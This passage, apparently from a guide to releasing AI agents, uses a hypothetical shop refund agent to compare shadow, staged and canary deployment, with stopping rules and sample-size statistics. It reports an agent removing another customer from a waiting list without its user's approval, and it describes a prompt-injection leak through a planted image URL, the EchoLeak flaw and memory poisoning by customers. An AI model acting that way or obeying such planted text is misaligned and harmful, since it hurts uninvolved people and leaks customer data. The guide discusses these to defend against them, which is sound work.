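The formula covers only one field, but in a real shop a refund may also change the order's status, cancel loyalty points, return an item to stock and add a line to the customer's history. The recorder's programmers have to reproduce each of these effects, and any they forget creates a new contradiction. The candidate may also refer to a new record that does not exist yet. GitHub's workflow software handles this case with temporary identifiers. An agent can give a proposed issue a placeholder name and use it in later requests, and the software substitutes the real issue number if it creates the issue.

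**A copy of the data** lets the shop's own code work out these effects. The candidate issues its refund in a duplicate of the order system, which updates the status, the points and the stock by the usual rules. Small copies are easy to make. The *API Documentation* for Trello's JavaScript version of Scientist describes cloning a single object in memory so that the new code can alter the clone while the old code alters the original. Copying an entire order system is harder. A copy made at 3 a.m. lacks every order placed since, and if 20,000 runs share one copy, each run's refunds appear in the others. The copy also covers only the shop's own systems, since the shop can't duplicate the payment provider.

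The shop can also run its real tool functions with their effects blocked. *sandboxed replay*, the documentation for a tool that replays recorded runs before release, describes an option that does this by cutting off network access and file writes. Running the real function is also useful in shadow, because its own checks reject a malformed order number before it attempts any blocked operation.

For the refund agent, a reasonable compromise is to simulate the refund amount and status on the order, return fake success responses for emails and record edits, and give less weight to anything the candidate does after its first write. Simulating loyalty points and stock would take far more work, and the candidate rarely reads them. A shop whose agent makes many linked changes to one record would do better with a copy.

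### Why reading is not harmless

A shadow candidate with read-only access still has side effects. It reads real people's orders, uses the same servers as the incumbent, costs money to run and may pass information to outsiders.

Personal data is the most obvious concern. If the candidate processes all 20,000 requests, the shop stores a second record of each customer's complaint, address and purchases, often in a log that engineers can open more freely than the order system. Zhou's list of privacy risks from language models includes logs that keep sensitive prompts beyond the authorised retention period, and outside model providers whose use conflicts with consent or with rules on where data may go. Shadow deployment makes the second risk more likely because teams often use it to try a new provider. That provider receives customers' complaints from the first shadow request, so the shop needs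 to settle the contract and the privacy notice before the run, even though no customer will see a reply.

The candidate's reads also compete with the incumbent's. Suppose the incumbent reads the order system three times per request and a more thorough candidate reads it twelve times. The candidate adds 240,000 reads a day to the usual 60,000, so the order system handles five times its normal load. If a supplier limits how many queries the shop may make per hour, the candidate can use up the allowance and leave the incumbent unable to work. GitHub warned that Scientist can reduce performance and advised running each experiment only as long as necessary. A slow candidate also delayed the user, because Scientist waited for both versions to finish before responding. Istio can mirror a fraction of the traffic, and the shop can likewise shadow only some of its requests. If each run cost 5p in model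 fees, shadowing every request would cost £1,000 a day, and shadowing one in ten would cost £100.

Some read operations also change data. Opening a message may mark it as read, so the clerk who should answer it may miss it. Fetching the next item from a work queue may remove it, and some download links work only once. Viewing a customer's record may update a "last viewed" field that staff use to check whether anyone is helping that customer. A read-only database credential blocks such changes only if they are made in that database under that credential. It doesn't stop a message from being marked as read by the email service, which handles the request as an ordinary read.

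Finally, a read request sends information to whoever answers it. If the candidate had a web search tool and searched for a customer's name and complaint, the search company would receive both. A courier's tracking service receives the parcel number, and perhaps a postcode. An attacker can exploit this by writing a complaint that tells the agent to fetch a photograph from the attacker's website and include the customer's order details in the URL. When the agent requests the photograph, the attacker receives those details, even though the agent hasn't sent an email or written to a database.

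Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a now-fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A shadow candidate reads the same hostile messages as the incumbent, probably with fewer people watching. The refund agent has no search tool and its machines can reach only a few addresses, which blocks most ways of leaking data like this. If the shop gave it a search tool, the recorder should treat each query as a write, and either intercept it or remove personal details before letting it through.

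### Staged mode in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system for running agents in CI, has a setting that works much like shadow deployment. GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains that one line in a workflow's settings turns the agent's writes into previews. The workflow runs in full on a real event, such as a new bug report, but where it would have created an issue, GitHub adds a preview to the run's summary page with the title, text, labels and assignees the issue would have had.

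Teams can apply the setting to all outputs or to one type, and the setting for a type overrides the general one. For example, an agent's comments can be real while its pull requests remain previews. This lets a team release lower-risk actions first, but it produces runs that are part shadow and part live. The agent may post a real comment saying that it has opened a pull request with a fix when no such pull request exists. The refund agent could do more harm. If its emails were real but its refunds were intercepted, it would promise customers money that never arrives. If one action reports on another, the shop should release them together or release the reporting action last.

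Staged mode largely avoids the double-refund problem because GitHub makes the agent's changes only after its run ends, even in live use. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, an agent that asks to create an issue is told "success" as soon as the software has recorded the request. If the agent looks for the issue during the run, it won't find it, whether or not staged mode is on. The previews are good evidence of what the agent would request in live use, because it can't see the effects of its requests during a live run either.

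If the shop also held back the refund agent's refunds until each run ended, the candidate would see the same effects of its own actions in shadow and production runs. The incumbent's refund could still appear on the order before a slow candidate finishes, and confuse it.

For GitHub's built-in outputs, the specification forbids any call that writes to GitHub in staged mode. Implementers also should not create a dedicated write token for an output type that is only used in staged mode. Teams can add their own output jobs, such as one that sends a Slack message, but these have weaker protection because each job's own code must check a variable that GitHub sets to "true" in staged mode. A Slack job that skips this check sends a real message during what the team believes is a preview.

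The variable only states the boundary, as a system prompt does, because the job's Slack credential works in either mode. Withholding the credential in staged mode would enforce the boundary. A team that can't arrange this can point the job at an empty test channel, run it in staged mode and check that no message arrives. It should repeat the check whenever someone edits the job. Staged mode is also off by default, so a workflow takes real actions if its author forgets to enable it.

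The previews show what GitHub would attempt, but not whether the attempt would succeed. For example, GitHub refuses to create an issue with a label that the repository lacks, and the specification permits but does not require staged mode to check for such problems. A preview can also expose private data if the logs are public, because it contains the full text of what the agent wrote. The specification lists this exposure among its threats.

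GitHub recommends turning on staged mode, triggering the workflow with a real event, reading the preview, and adjusting the prompt until the output looks correct, then turning staged mode off. This procedure has no existing system to compare the agent with and sets no minimum number of runs. That is reasonable for an agent that writes comments, because a maintainer can delete them. For an agent that issues refunds, a handful of correct-looking previews would be unlikely to reveal an error that occurs once in 1,000 requests.

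### Agreement with the incumbent

The shop has thousands of runs a day, so it can calculate how often the candidate agrees with the incumbent. If they propose the same refund in 91 per cent of 20,000 daily requests, they disagree on the other 1,800.

Some of these disagreements come from chance. Scientist's README warns that data may change between the two runs, and recommends first running an experiment with the old code on both sides. Agents need this check even more, because the same model can produce different decisions from the same input. The shop can run a second copy of the incumbent in shadow, with its writes intercepted too. If that copy agrees with the working incumbent on 94 per cent of requests, 1,200 disagreements a day are normal, and the candidate adds only about 600. If the incumbent is a team of clerks, the shop can ask a second clerk to decide a sample of the same cases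 without seeing the original decisions.

A disagreement may also be the clerks' mistake, since they may have been refusing refunds that the returns policy allows. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing the candidate with policy expectations as well as with production behaviour. For the refund agent, a program can check every run for refunds that exceed the order's price or fall outside the returns period, whatever the incumbent did.

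People have to judge the rest. Pan and colleagues found that 74 per cent of production agents depend mainly on human evaluation. At one minute each, 1,800 disagreements take 30 hours to review, so the shop would have to read a sample. The sample should favour large amounts, because proposing £400 where the incumbent paid £40 counts as one disagreement, the same as proposing £39. It should also include some cases where the candidate and the incumbent agree, because if they use the same underlying model, they may make the same mistake, and the agreement rate will count it as a success.

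### Reported trials

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow trial in a working agent system, but the trial tested an observer that checks the agent's output, not the agent itself. One of the observer's rules looks for repeated boilerplate, a sign of fabricated content. On its first production run, the rule raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. If the observer had been enforcing its verdicts, the same false alarm would have recurred every day. The researchers corrected the rule that day, then ran the observer in shadow for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, with no alarms.

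The first day is the stronger evidence for shadow running, because live data exposed a fault that the offline tests had missed. The 26 quiet days are weaker evidence than they seem, because an observer with an 11 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, independent of the other days, would still go 26 days without one about 5 per cent of the time. The quiet days are also little evidence that the observer would catch a real fault. The researchers tested that offline, where the corrected observer caught all six faults and raised no false alarm in four harmless cases.

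Such trials have a longer history in medicine, where they are called "silent trials". *AI as an intervention* describes them as running a model in the background without influencing clinical decisions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports one at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, which tested a model that predicts how long a patient will stay. From January to June 2024, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions to the heart services. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and later compared them with the actual stays.

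This design has two advantages over the shop's. The hospital could score the model against how long each patient actually stayed, so it did not have to treat the clinicians' opinions as correct. Nobody saw the predictions, so they could not change the length of the stay. The model also had no tools and produced one answer per patient, so it never had to continue from a state that differed from the real one. The shop has no comparable outcome to score the candidate against, because it can see what happened after the incumbent paid £25 but not what would have happened if the candidate had paid £40.

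Some of the checks medical researchers make in a silent trial do apply to agents. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of models that help choose heart drugs, recommends checking whether the necessary data is available, how quickly the model answers, how it performs for different groups of patients, and how often it encounters patients it was not built for. For the refund agent, similar checks would cover missing order records, slow replies, and complaints in languages or about products that the team never tested. The shop can measure most of these without knowing the right refund or relying on anything that happened after an intercepted write.

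Medical researchers do not treat a silent trial as sufficient for release. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a systematic review, proposes three stages: silent logging that only the investigators can see, a pilot in which clinicians can always overrule the model, and a randomised trial that measures accuracy, effects on workflow and safety. Only the last two stages can show how people respond to the model's output. For the refund agent, that evidence is available only once it issues real refunds to customers.

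## Canary deployment and how it differs from shadow

In a canary deployment, the candidate agent's actions affect real customers. If a customer reports a broken kettle, for example, the candidate issues the refund and emails the customer. The team compares the candidate's results with those of the current agent before giving the candidate more work or withdrawing it.

### Google's method

For a canary deployment, according to Google, a team needs a way to give the new version to part of the service, a way to evaluate whether that version is good or bad, and a release process that acts on the result. In Google's example, the new version of a web service fails on 20 per cent of requests. Giving it only 5 per cent of the traffic limits the failures to 1 per cent of all requests, but that may look like ordinary noise. Engineers therefore have to measure each version separately, which makes the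 20 per cent failure rate obvious.

The old version has to run alongside the new one. Google warns against replacing the whole service and comparing results before and after, because time is one of the biggest causes of change in any measurement. After a Monday release, for example, engineers would be comparing a working day with a weekend. For the shop, a batch of badly packed kettles could double the complaints overnight. If both versions are running, both receive the extra complaints and the comparison stays fair.

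A comparison can still miss a fault that affects both groups. If the candidate reads the order database so often that it slows every reply, the two versions look equally slow. Google therefore also recommends absolute limits, and the shop could set one on response time.

Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* illustrates why. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code each affected different users on a different schedule. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline in quality, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

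### Assigning customers to the candidate

If the shop chose a version at random for every step, the candidate might refund the kettle and the incumbent might write the email. The team then could not tell which version was responsible for a mistake in the email. Google similarly advises keeping a job with several stages on either the canary's machines or the control's machines throughout.

Even a whole session is too small a unit for the refund agent, because the customer may write again the next day and refer to what the first version told her. The shop should assign each customer to one version until the canary ends. For a coding agent, the unit might be a task, or a whole repository if the tasks in it affect one another.

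The application can do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. It hashes the customer's number together with a label for this canary, and scales the result to between 0 and 9,999. The roughly 5 per cent of customers with results below 500 get the candidate. To widen the canary to 20 per cent, the shop raises the threshold to 2,000, and customers who already had the candidate keep it. A new label for the next canary selects different customers, so the same people don't bear the risk of every release.

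The team should count each case under the agent it was first assigned to, even if the other agent or a staff member finished it. The canary's rules send refunds above £50 to the incumbent, and the candidate may pass other hard cases to staff. If the team left those cases out of the candidate's results but kept similar ones in the incumbent's, the candidate would look better only because its results covered easier requests.

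The candidate must also stay the same throughout the canary. Lonkar argues that an agent should not be able to change itself during this stage, because the team would then be monitoring a different agent from the one that passed the earlier tests. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), on canaries for robots and other embodied agents, treats a system's identity as stable if its hash does not change during the canary. The shop could likewise hash the prompt, tool descriptions and settings every hour.

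### Stopping rules

Lonkar recommends deciding what would stop the canary, and who has the authority to stop it, before it begins. A team that has spent months on a candidate can usually find a reason to dismiss the first bad refund as a special case. The shop might write down these rules.

| What the team watches | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds, confirmed by staff | One | The canary stops |
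| Emails to anyone but the customer who wrote | One | The canary stops |
| Total refunds by the canary in a day | £25,000 | Refunds pause until staff have checked them |
| Errors that staff have to correct | Significantly more than the incumbent's | The canary stops |
| Refund requests in one session | Three | Staff take over the session |

Most of these are fixed limits, which need no statistics. Only the comparison with the incumbent needs a statistical test.

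Google suggests using perhaps a dozen measures at most to judge a canary, because each one needs a definition of acceptable behaviour and can raise false alarms. Each measure should also cover a period no longer than the canary, since an hourly error count for a 30-minute canary will include errors from before it started.

Teams need to measure how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation of why its evaluations missed an earlier decline in Claude's quality. Part of the reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A refund agent that looks up the wrong order, notices and tries again may still pay the right amount, but the extra tool calls would reveal the fault before it caused a wrong payment.

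Response time matters as much as the limit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and services, recommends that a test specify the guardrails, the data that reveals a breach, the rollback action and the time allowed for the rollback. The refund canary handles about 42 sessions an hour. If an alarm sounds at midnight and a manager reads it at eight, the candidate will have handled more than 330 further sessions. Software must therefore be able to stop the canary without waiting for the manager.

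AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends connecting quality alarms directly to the rollback procedure. It also advises teams to trigger a rollback deliberately, because an untested procedure may fail in an emergency.

### Long tasks and late complaints

Google says a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. The refund agent finishes in minutes, but a coding agent may work on a task for a day. If the team compares results after four hours, most of the finished tasks will be short, and a candidate that does badly on long tasks will look fine. The team can avoid this by waiting until every task that started in a fixed period has ended, then comparing the results of all of them. Anthropic suggests checking long work at intermediate points where the agent should have made particular changes, which would let a team find problems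 in unfinished tasks.

A long task should also stay with the version that started it. Old and new versions of Anthropic's research agents overlap during updates, and Anthropic can't simply restart a failed run from the beginning, because restarts are expensive and frustrate users.

The refund agent's tasks are short, but their consequences may take weeks to appear. A customer who receives £40 she isn't owed probably won't complain, and one whose refund never arrived may not notice until her next bank statement. If the shop waits 14 days for complaints before it counts a session as clean, the full results of a three-day canary won't be available until day 17.

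### Shared records and memory

A canary can affect its own comparison group. In Google's example, one client sends two requests, and the canary's answer to the first changes the content of the second, which goes to the control. Keeping each customer on one version prevents this for a single customer, but agents also write to records that other customers' cases depend on, so the canary can still affect the control group.

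Suppose the candidate adds a note to the kettle's product page saying that the handle often breaks. The incumbent reads the note when another customer complains, and refunds her without asking for a photograph. If the note is wrong, the candidate has caused an error that is counted in the incumbent's results, so the gap between the groups understates the harm. If the candidate's own error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent but its notes also push the incumbent's rate from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the measured difference is half a percentage point. The team would need about 16,800 sessions in each group to detect that reliably, compared with about 3,800 for a full point.

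An agent with persistent memory has the same problem if both versions share a memory store. The shop can give each version its own memory and label every record edit with the version that made it. It can also assign all complaints about one product to one version, although this leaves fewer independent units to compare. During canary, staff must approve the refund agent's edits, which slows the spread of bad notes if staff recognise them.

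### What rollback can restore

When a canary fails, the team first sends all new requests to the existing version. Ordinary web software needs little else, and AWS aims to restore the previous version within minutes. But an agent leaves behind open sessions, altered records and completed actions, which redirecting new requests does not address.

Rolling back a canary requires a decision about sessions in progress. If the shop cuts one off after the kettle refund but before the email, the customer receives £40 without an explanation. Letting a faulty candidate finish could be worse. The safest choice is usually to withdraw its tools and pass the case to staff, with a list of what it has already done. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* notes that a network change may similarly be correct once complete but unsafe while an agent is applying it. A rollback halfway through may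 leave the network in a state that neither version was meant to handle.

Restoring the configuration takes more than the old prompt. According to Lonkar, a team may also need the earlier tool versions, routing settings and a way to convert stored memory back to the old format. Restoring a memory snapshot removes the candidate's notes, but if both versions share the store, it also removes whatever the incumbent stored since the canary began.

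Changing the configuration cannot recall a sent email or a paid refund. Lonkar recommends compensating actions, such as a second email that corrects the first, and advises teams to identify irreversible actions before enabling the candidate. For a wrong refund of £20, the shop would probably let the customer keep the money. If the shop held payments for an hour, a rollback could cancel the most recent refunds.

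### How many clean sessions are enough

Suppose staff find no wrongful action in the canary's first n sessions. The true rate, p, may still be above zero. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels; at 99 per cent, the 3 becomes 4.6.

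The times below are for the canary's 1,000 sessions a day.

| What the shop wants to establish | Sessions needed | Time at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful actions below 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence | 2,995 clean | 3 days |
| Wrongful actions below 1 in 1,000, with 99 per cent confidence | 4,603 clean | 5 days |
| Wrongful actions below 1 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence | 29,956 clean | 30 days |
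| Whether ordinary errors have risen from 2 to 3 per cent | About 3,800 in each group | 4 days |

Three clean days are reassuring, but the agent could still issue almost 20 wrongful refunds a day in full production. With a £50 cap, those refunds would cost the shop up to £1,000 a day by the expected-loss formula.

The bound also assumes that staff would notice every wrongful action. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thorough their detection methods were. If reviewers catch only half of the wrongful refunds, 2,995 apparently clean sessions rule out only rates of 1 in 500 or higher, instead of 1 in 1,000 or higher. Checking that many sessions at a minute each takes about 50 hours, and reviewers may catch fewer wrongful refunds as they tire.

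Ordinary errors, such as an email that gives the wrong delivery date, happen in both groups, so the shop has to compare two rates. A common approximation for the number of sessions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the incumbent's error rate and p₂ is the candidate's. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For 2 and 3 per cent, n is about 3,800.

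If software can detect the errors, the shop can compare the canary with the incumbent's other 19,000 sessions a day. The incumbent's term in the formula is then divided by 19, and the canary needs only about 2,400 sessions. If people have to judge each email, equal groups require fewer reviews in total, although reviewing both would take about 127 hours.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends exposing a prompt change to 5 to 10 per cent of traffic and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. For the shop, the low end is 1,000 sessions, which would rule out only wrongful-refund rates above about 3 in 1,000, or 60 a day in full production. The high end is 4,000 sessions, enough to detect the rise in ordinary errors but not to rule out a wrongful-refund rate of 1 in 10,000. That may be enough for an application that only writes text, but an agent that makes payments needs a longer canary.

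Requiring zero failures will also reject some good candidates. A candidate that makes one wrongful refund per 10,000 sessions is ten times better than the 1-in-1,000 target, but it has about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one within 2,995 sessions. The shop may accept that risk, since it can investigate the refund and start a new canary.

### The cost of checking repeatedly

The formula for comparing error rates assumes that the team tests once, at the planned number of sessions. In practice, people check the results every day. Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first "significant" result is called peeking. If the two versions are equally good and the team does this daily for ten days, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 19 per cent. Peeking can also lead a team to promote a candidate whose results were good by chance.

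The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent equally among the planned checks. With ten checks, each gets 0.5 per cent, and the number of sessions needed in each group rises from about 3,800 to about 6,500.

Sequential tests do this more efficiently. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes a system at Netflix that keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often engineers check the results. It stops a canary when there is strong enough evidence either of a difference or that any difference is too small to matter. The test took about 65 seconds to detect that one new version made videos slower to start, and about 11 seconds to detect playback failures on some devices in another case. The earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

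The shop can't expect that speed, because its canary handles less than one request in 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues also warn that their test for event counts assumes a steady rate, which rarely holds over a long canary because usage varies through the day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents a sequential test for such counts that lets the rate vary over time.

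Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions because an average can hide a harmful change. For example, the refund agent's average payment could stay at £25 while more customers receive either nothing or £50.

Repeated checking weakens the rule of three as well. Suppose the shop finds one wrongful refund in its first 2,995 sessions. It would then need about 4,740 sessions in total, with no further failures, to bring the upper bound back to 1 in 1,000. If the shop promotes the candidate after either a clean first run or a successful extension, a candidate with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. The shop can allow for a second chance only if it plans for one before the canary starts.

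### When sessions depend on one another

The rule of three assumes that the 2,995 sessions are independent. Lonkar warns against this assumption where tasks share a user or a common state. Fixed assignment guarantees some of this sharing, since it sends a customer's later messages to the same version.

A standard correction divides the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions in each related group and ρ is the correlation between them. If complaints come in groups of five about the same product, with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3. As a rough guide, 2,995 sessions then count as about 1,000 independent ones, and the upper bound is 3 in 1,000.

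A fault that affects every session on some days, such as a bad edit to the returns policy, is harder to rule out because each day counts as only one observation. Three clean days exclude only faults that occur on more than 63 per cent of days, and even 30 clean days lower that threshold only to about 9.5 per cent.

Running the canary on a smaller share of requests for longer helps, though it slows the release. At 1 per cent of requests, the canary takes 15 days to collect 3,000 sessions. It exposes no more customers than a three-day canary at 5 per cent, but it covers two weekends and more changes in stock and policy. It also leaves time for complaints to arrive before the last customers join.

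### Share of work and size of permission

Canary exposure depends on both the share of requests that the candidate handles and what it may do with each. A canary with 5 per cent of traffic and a £500 cap handles a smaller share of requests than one with 50 per cent and a £50 cap, but has broader permission on each.

A canary with a £50 refund cap provides no evidence about larger refunds, so the shop needs a separate trial for them. The first canary sends requests above £50 to the incumbent. If these make up 10 per cent of requests, the candidate is allowed to carry out its decision in only 900 of the day's 1,000 sessions, which also reduces the evidence about small refunds.

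| Canary | Relevant sessions per day | Time to rule out 1 wrongful refund in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of requests, refunds up to £50 | 900 | 3.3 days |
| 50 per cent of requests, refunds up to £50 | 9,000 | 8 hours |
| 5 per cent of requests, only those above £50 | 100 | 30 days |
| 50 per cent of requests, only those above £50 | 1,000 | 3 days |

The shop might want stronger evidence for larger refunds, because each mistake costs more. But ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 300 days at 100 relevant sessions a day, so staff approval is a more practical safeguard for these refunds than a longer canary.

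Online companies face a similar problem. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that 60 per cent of LinkedIn's experiments affected less than 10 per cent of active users, so their effective samples were far smaller than the site's total traffic.

Xu and colleagues also advise widening a canary's share in steps. The early steps, at a few per cent of traffic, are for limiting harm, and a later step at 50 per cent is for measuring the effect. The variance of a comparison is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], where q is the new version's share, so it is lowest at 50 per cent and about five times as high at 5 per cent. They therefore tell teams to move on quickly once the risk looks small, then spend at least a week at 50 per cent. In their example, a change that reduces revenue by 1 per cent loses more over two weeks at 10 per cent of traffic than over two days at 50 per cent, and the team can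 detect the loss only at 50 per cent.

The advice works for the shop's ordinary errors but less well for wrongful refunds. Ruling out a given rate of wrongful refunds takes the same number of clean sessions whatever the candidate's share of traffic, so a larger share doesn't reduce the number of customers exposed. It only gives staff less time to notice a problem and stop the canary. At 50 per cent, the candidate could pay thousands of refunds before the first customer complained.

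Ge and colleagues list permissions and approval policies among the things a team may have to version and review for each release. Raising the cap from £50 to £500 is therefore a release, even if nobody edited the prompt or the code. The shop should also raise the share and the cap at different times. If it raises both at once and complaints increase, it won't know which change to reverse.

### Shadow and canary compared

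| | Shadow | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| What is real | The requests and order records; the recorder intercepts refunds, emails and edits | The requests and records, and every permitted refund, email and edit |
| What the team learns | What the candidate would decide, most reliably before its first intercepted call | What follows from its actions, such as declined payments, customer replies and corrections by staff |
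| What the team compares | Both versions on the same request | Each version on different customers |
| What can suffer harm | Private data, shared systems and the budget | All of these, plus customers, their records and the shop's money |
| What rollback means | Switching the candidate off; customers need no correction | Moving new requests to the incumbent, settling open sessions and repairing what is repairable |

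Shadow deployment is a more sensitive test of an agent's decisions than a canary because both versions receive the same complaints, so a difference between them can't come from one version getting harder cases. In a canary, each version handles different complaints, and one set may be harder by chance, so the team needs thousands of sessions to detect a difference of one percentage point.

While the candidate handles 5 per cent of requests as a canary, it can also shadow the incumbent on the rest, including about 1,900 a day that need refunds of more than £50. Staff could then review 2,995 of the candidate's proposals for large refunds from less than two days of traffic, instead of waiting 30 days for a live trial. They would see a proposal to refund £400 for a £40 kettle before the shop raised the cap, though the shop would still need the live trial.

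### Borderline cases

Release arrangements often mix features of shadow and canary deployment. An arrangement is shadow if the candidate's output can't affect anyone outside the test. Otherwise, it is a canary only if it also limits the candidate's share of the work, includes a comparison group and gives the team a way to withdraw the candidate.

Suppose the refund agent drafts each refund and email, and a clerk approves them before anything goes out. The shop should treat this as a canary with a narrow permission, even though a person approves every action, because the draft may lead the clerk to approve a wrong amount that she would not have chosen herself. Zhou recommends shadow use for high-risk features at first, then limited rollouts with predefined stopping criteria for features that directly influence what users do. Drafts that a clerk approves belong in the second group. If the clerk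 decides the case before she sees the draft, and can't change her decision afterwards, the arrangement is shadow.

A release to employees only is live rather than shadow if the agent gives them real refunds on their own orders. It is a canary if the shop assigns employees at random to the candidate or the incumbent, but a poor one, because it gives evidence only about employees. They differ from customers in that they know the returns policy, write clearly and forgive mistakes. Anthropic tested a new system-prompt instruction for its coding agent internally for several weeks, and its usual evaluations found no decline. It released the change on 16 April 2026 and withdrew it four days later, after a broader evaluation found a 3 per cent drop. Another fault was hard to reproduce partly because of an experiment that ran only inside the company. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use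 exactly the version that the public receives.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two live versions and compares the results. Google describes canarying as effectively an A/B testing process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* classes A/B tests as active because real users pass through the new version, so an A/B test of an agent with live tools is not a shadow deployment. It is also a canary if it limits the harm the new version can do, for example by giving it 5 per cent of customers, capping refunds and setting stopping rules. A test that gives an untried agent half the customers on the first day, to find out which version they prefer, does not limit harm enough to be a canary.

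An agent in GitHub's staged mode can post live comments while only previewing its code changes. The team should classify each type of output separately. The code changes are in shadow. If the agent comments on every new issue, the comments are in production rather than canary, because the setting limits what the agent may do but still lets it handle every issue. To run the comments as a canary, the team would have to enable them on a random fraction of issues and compare those with the rest. Because a live comment may refer to a previewed code change, the team should apply the stricter rules for live actions to the whole run.

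## Full production, and when permissions should be withdrawn

After a successful canary, the refund agent handles all 20,000 requests a day. It still shouldn't have every permission its tools could support, because it may now encounter situations that didn't arise during the canary on 5 per cent of requests.

### What production adds

Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from the executor of a customer who has died. A three-day canary of 3,000 sessions has a 74 per cent chance of including none of these requests, while full production receives about two a day. The agent may handle them well, but the shop has no evidence that it will.

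Hostile users are a bigger problem. The rule of three assumes that later sessions resemble those in the canary, but fraudsters can choose their wording to exploit the agent. During the canary, 95 per cent of fraudsters' accounts reach the incumbent. In production they all reach the agent, and anyone who finds wording that produces a £500 refund can reuse it from other accounts or post it online. The error rate among ordinary customers is then a poor guide to the shop's losses.

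An agent with persistent memory also changes as it works. If it saves one note per 100 sessions, it will save 30 during the canary stage and 73,000 in a year of production. Some of these notes will be out of date, and a customer may have worded a complaint to make the agent save a note that would benefit him later. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists memory among the components that attackers can exploit.

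Agents can also harm people who never contacted them. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The refund agent could do something similar if it had permission to edit the records of customers other than the one who wrote to it.

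### Limits and approvals that should remain

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval before any high-impact action and wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as when deleting critical records. They want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself may fail to ask in the cases it has misjudged.

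Limits suit frequent actions where a mistake does little harm, while approval is better for rare actions where a mistake could do serious harm. The shop might keep these controls on the refund agent permanently.

| Action | Control in full production | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to £500 | A cap on each refund and a shared daily ceiling | Staff can't review thousands a day, and the cap limits the cost of a mistake |
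| Refund above £500 | Staff approval | There are few of them, and each mistake is expensive |
| Email | Only to the customer who wrote, with an hourly limit | Nobody can unsend an email, and one fault could reach thousands of people |
| Change to a customer's bank details | Staff approval after contacting the customer another way | Someone using a stolen account could redirect refunds |
| Deletion of a customer record | Staff approval and a delay | The record may be hard to rebuild |
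| Change to the agent's own limits or logs | Never allowed | The agent could remove the other controls or hide what it did |

Approval can fail when it becomes routine. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had seen, and staff who review refunds could likewise refuse fewer wrongful ones over time. Suppose the agent proposes 100 refunds a day that are each above £500, and one in 1,000 is wrongful. Staff would see a wrongful one about every ten days. A clerk who approved everything unread would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, so nobody would have much reason to suspect that she wasn't reading the requests.

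Staff can give each approval more attention when there are fewer of them. At one minute each, 100 approvals take less than two hours a day. If the threshold were £50 and 10 per cent of requests exceeded it, staff would need 33 hours a day. The shop can also measure how attentive clerks are by adding fake refunds that should be refused to the queue, with payment blocked, and counting how many the clerks catch.

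AWS's *Appendix A*, which lists the practices in Amazon's Agentic AI Lens, includes using multiple reviewers for critical operations. If two clerks each miss 40 per cent of wrongful refunds independently, only 16 per cent get past both. But a clerk who knows that a colleague has approved a refund may check it less carefully, so each should decide before seeing the other's decision. The six agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions. This is cheaper, but gives less protection if the agents share a model.

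Software can also rely on old approvals. The agencies warn against checking an agent's rights only at start-up. In their hypothetical example, a support agent keeps using stored permission decisions after an attacker takes over its scheduling tool, and the attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop's software should check every refund against the limits in force at that moment.

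### Changes that send an agent back

After a change, the agent should return to the earliest stage whose evidence is no longer reliable, then repeat the later stages. The table follows this rule, which is a judgement that nobody appears to have tested.

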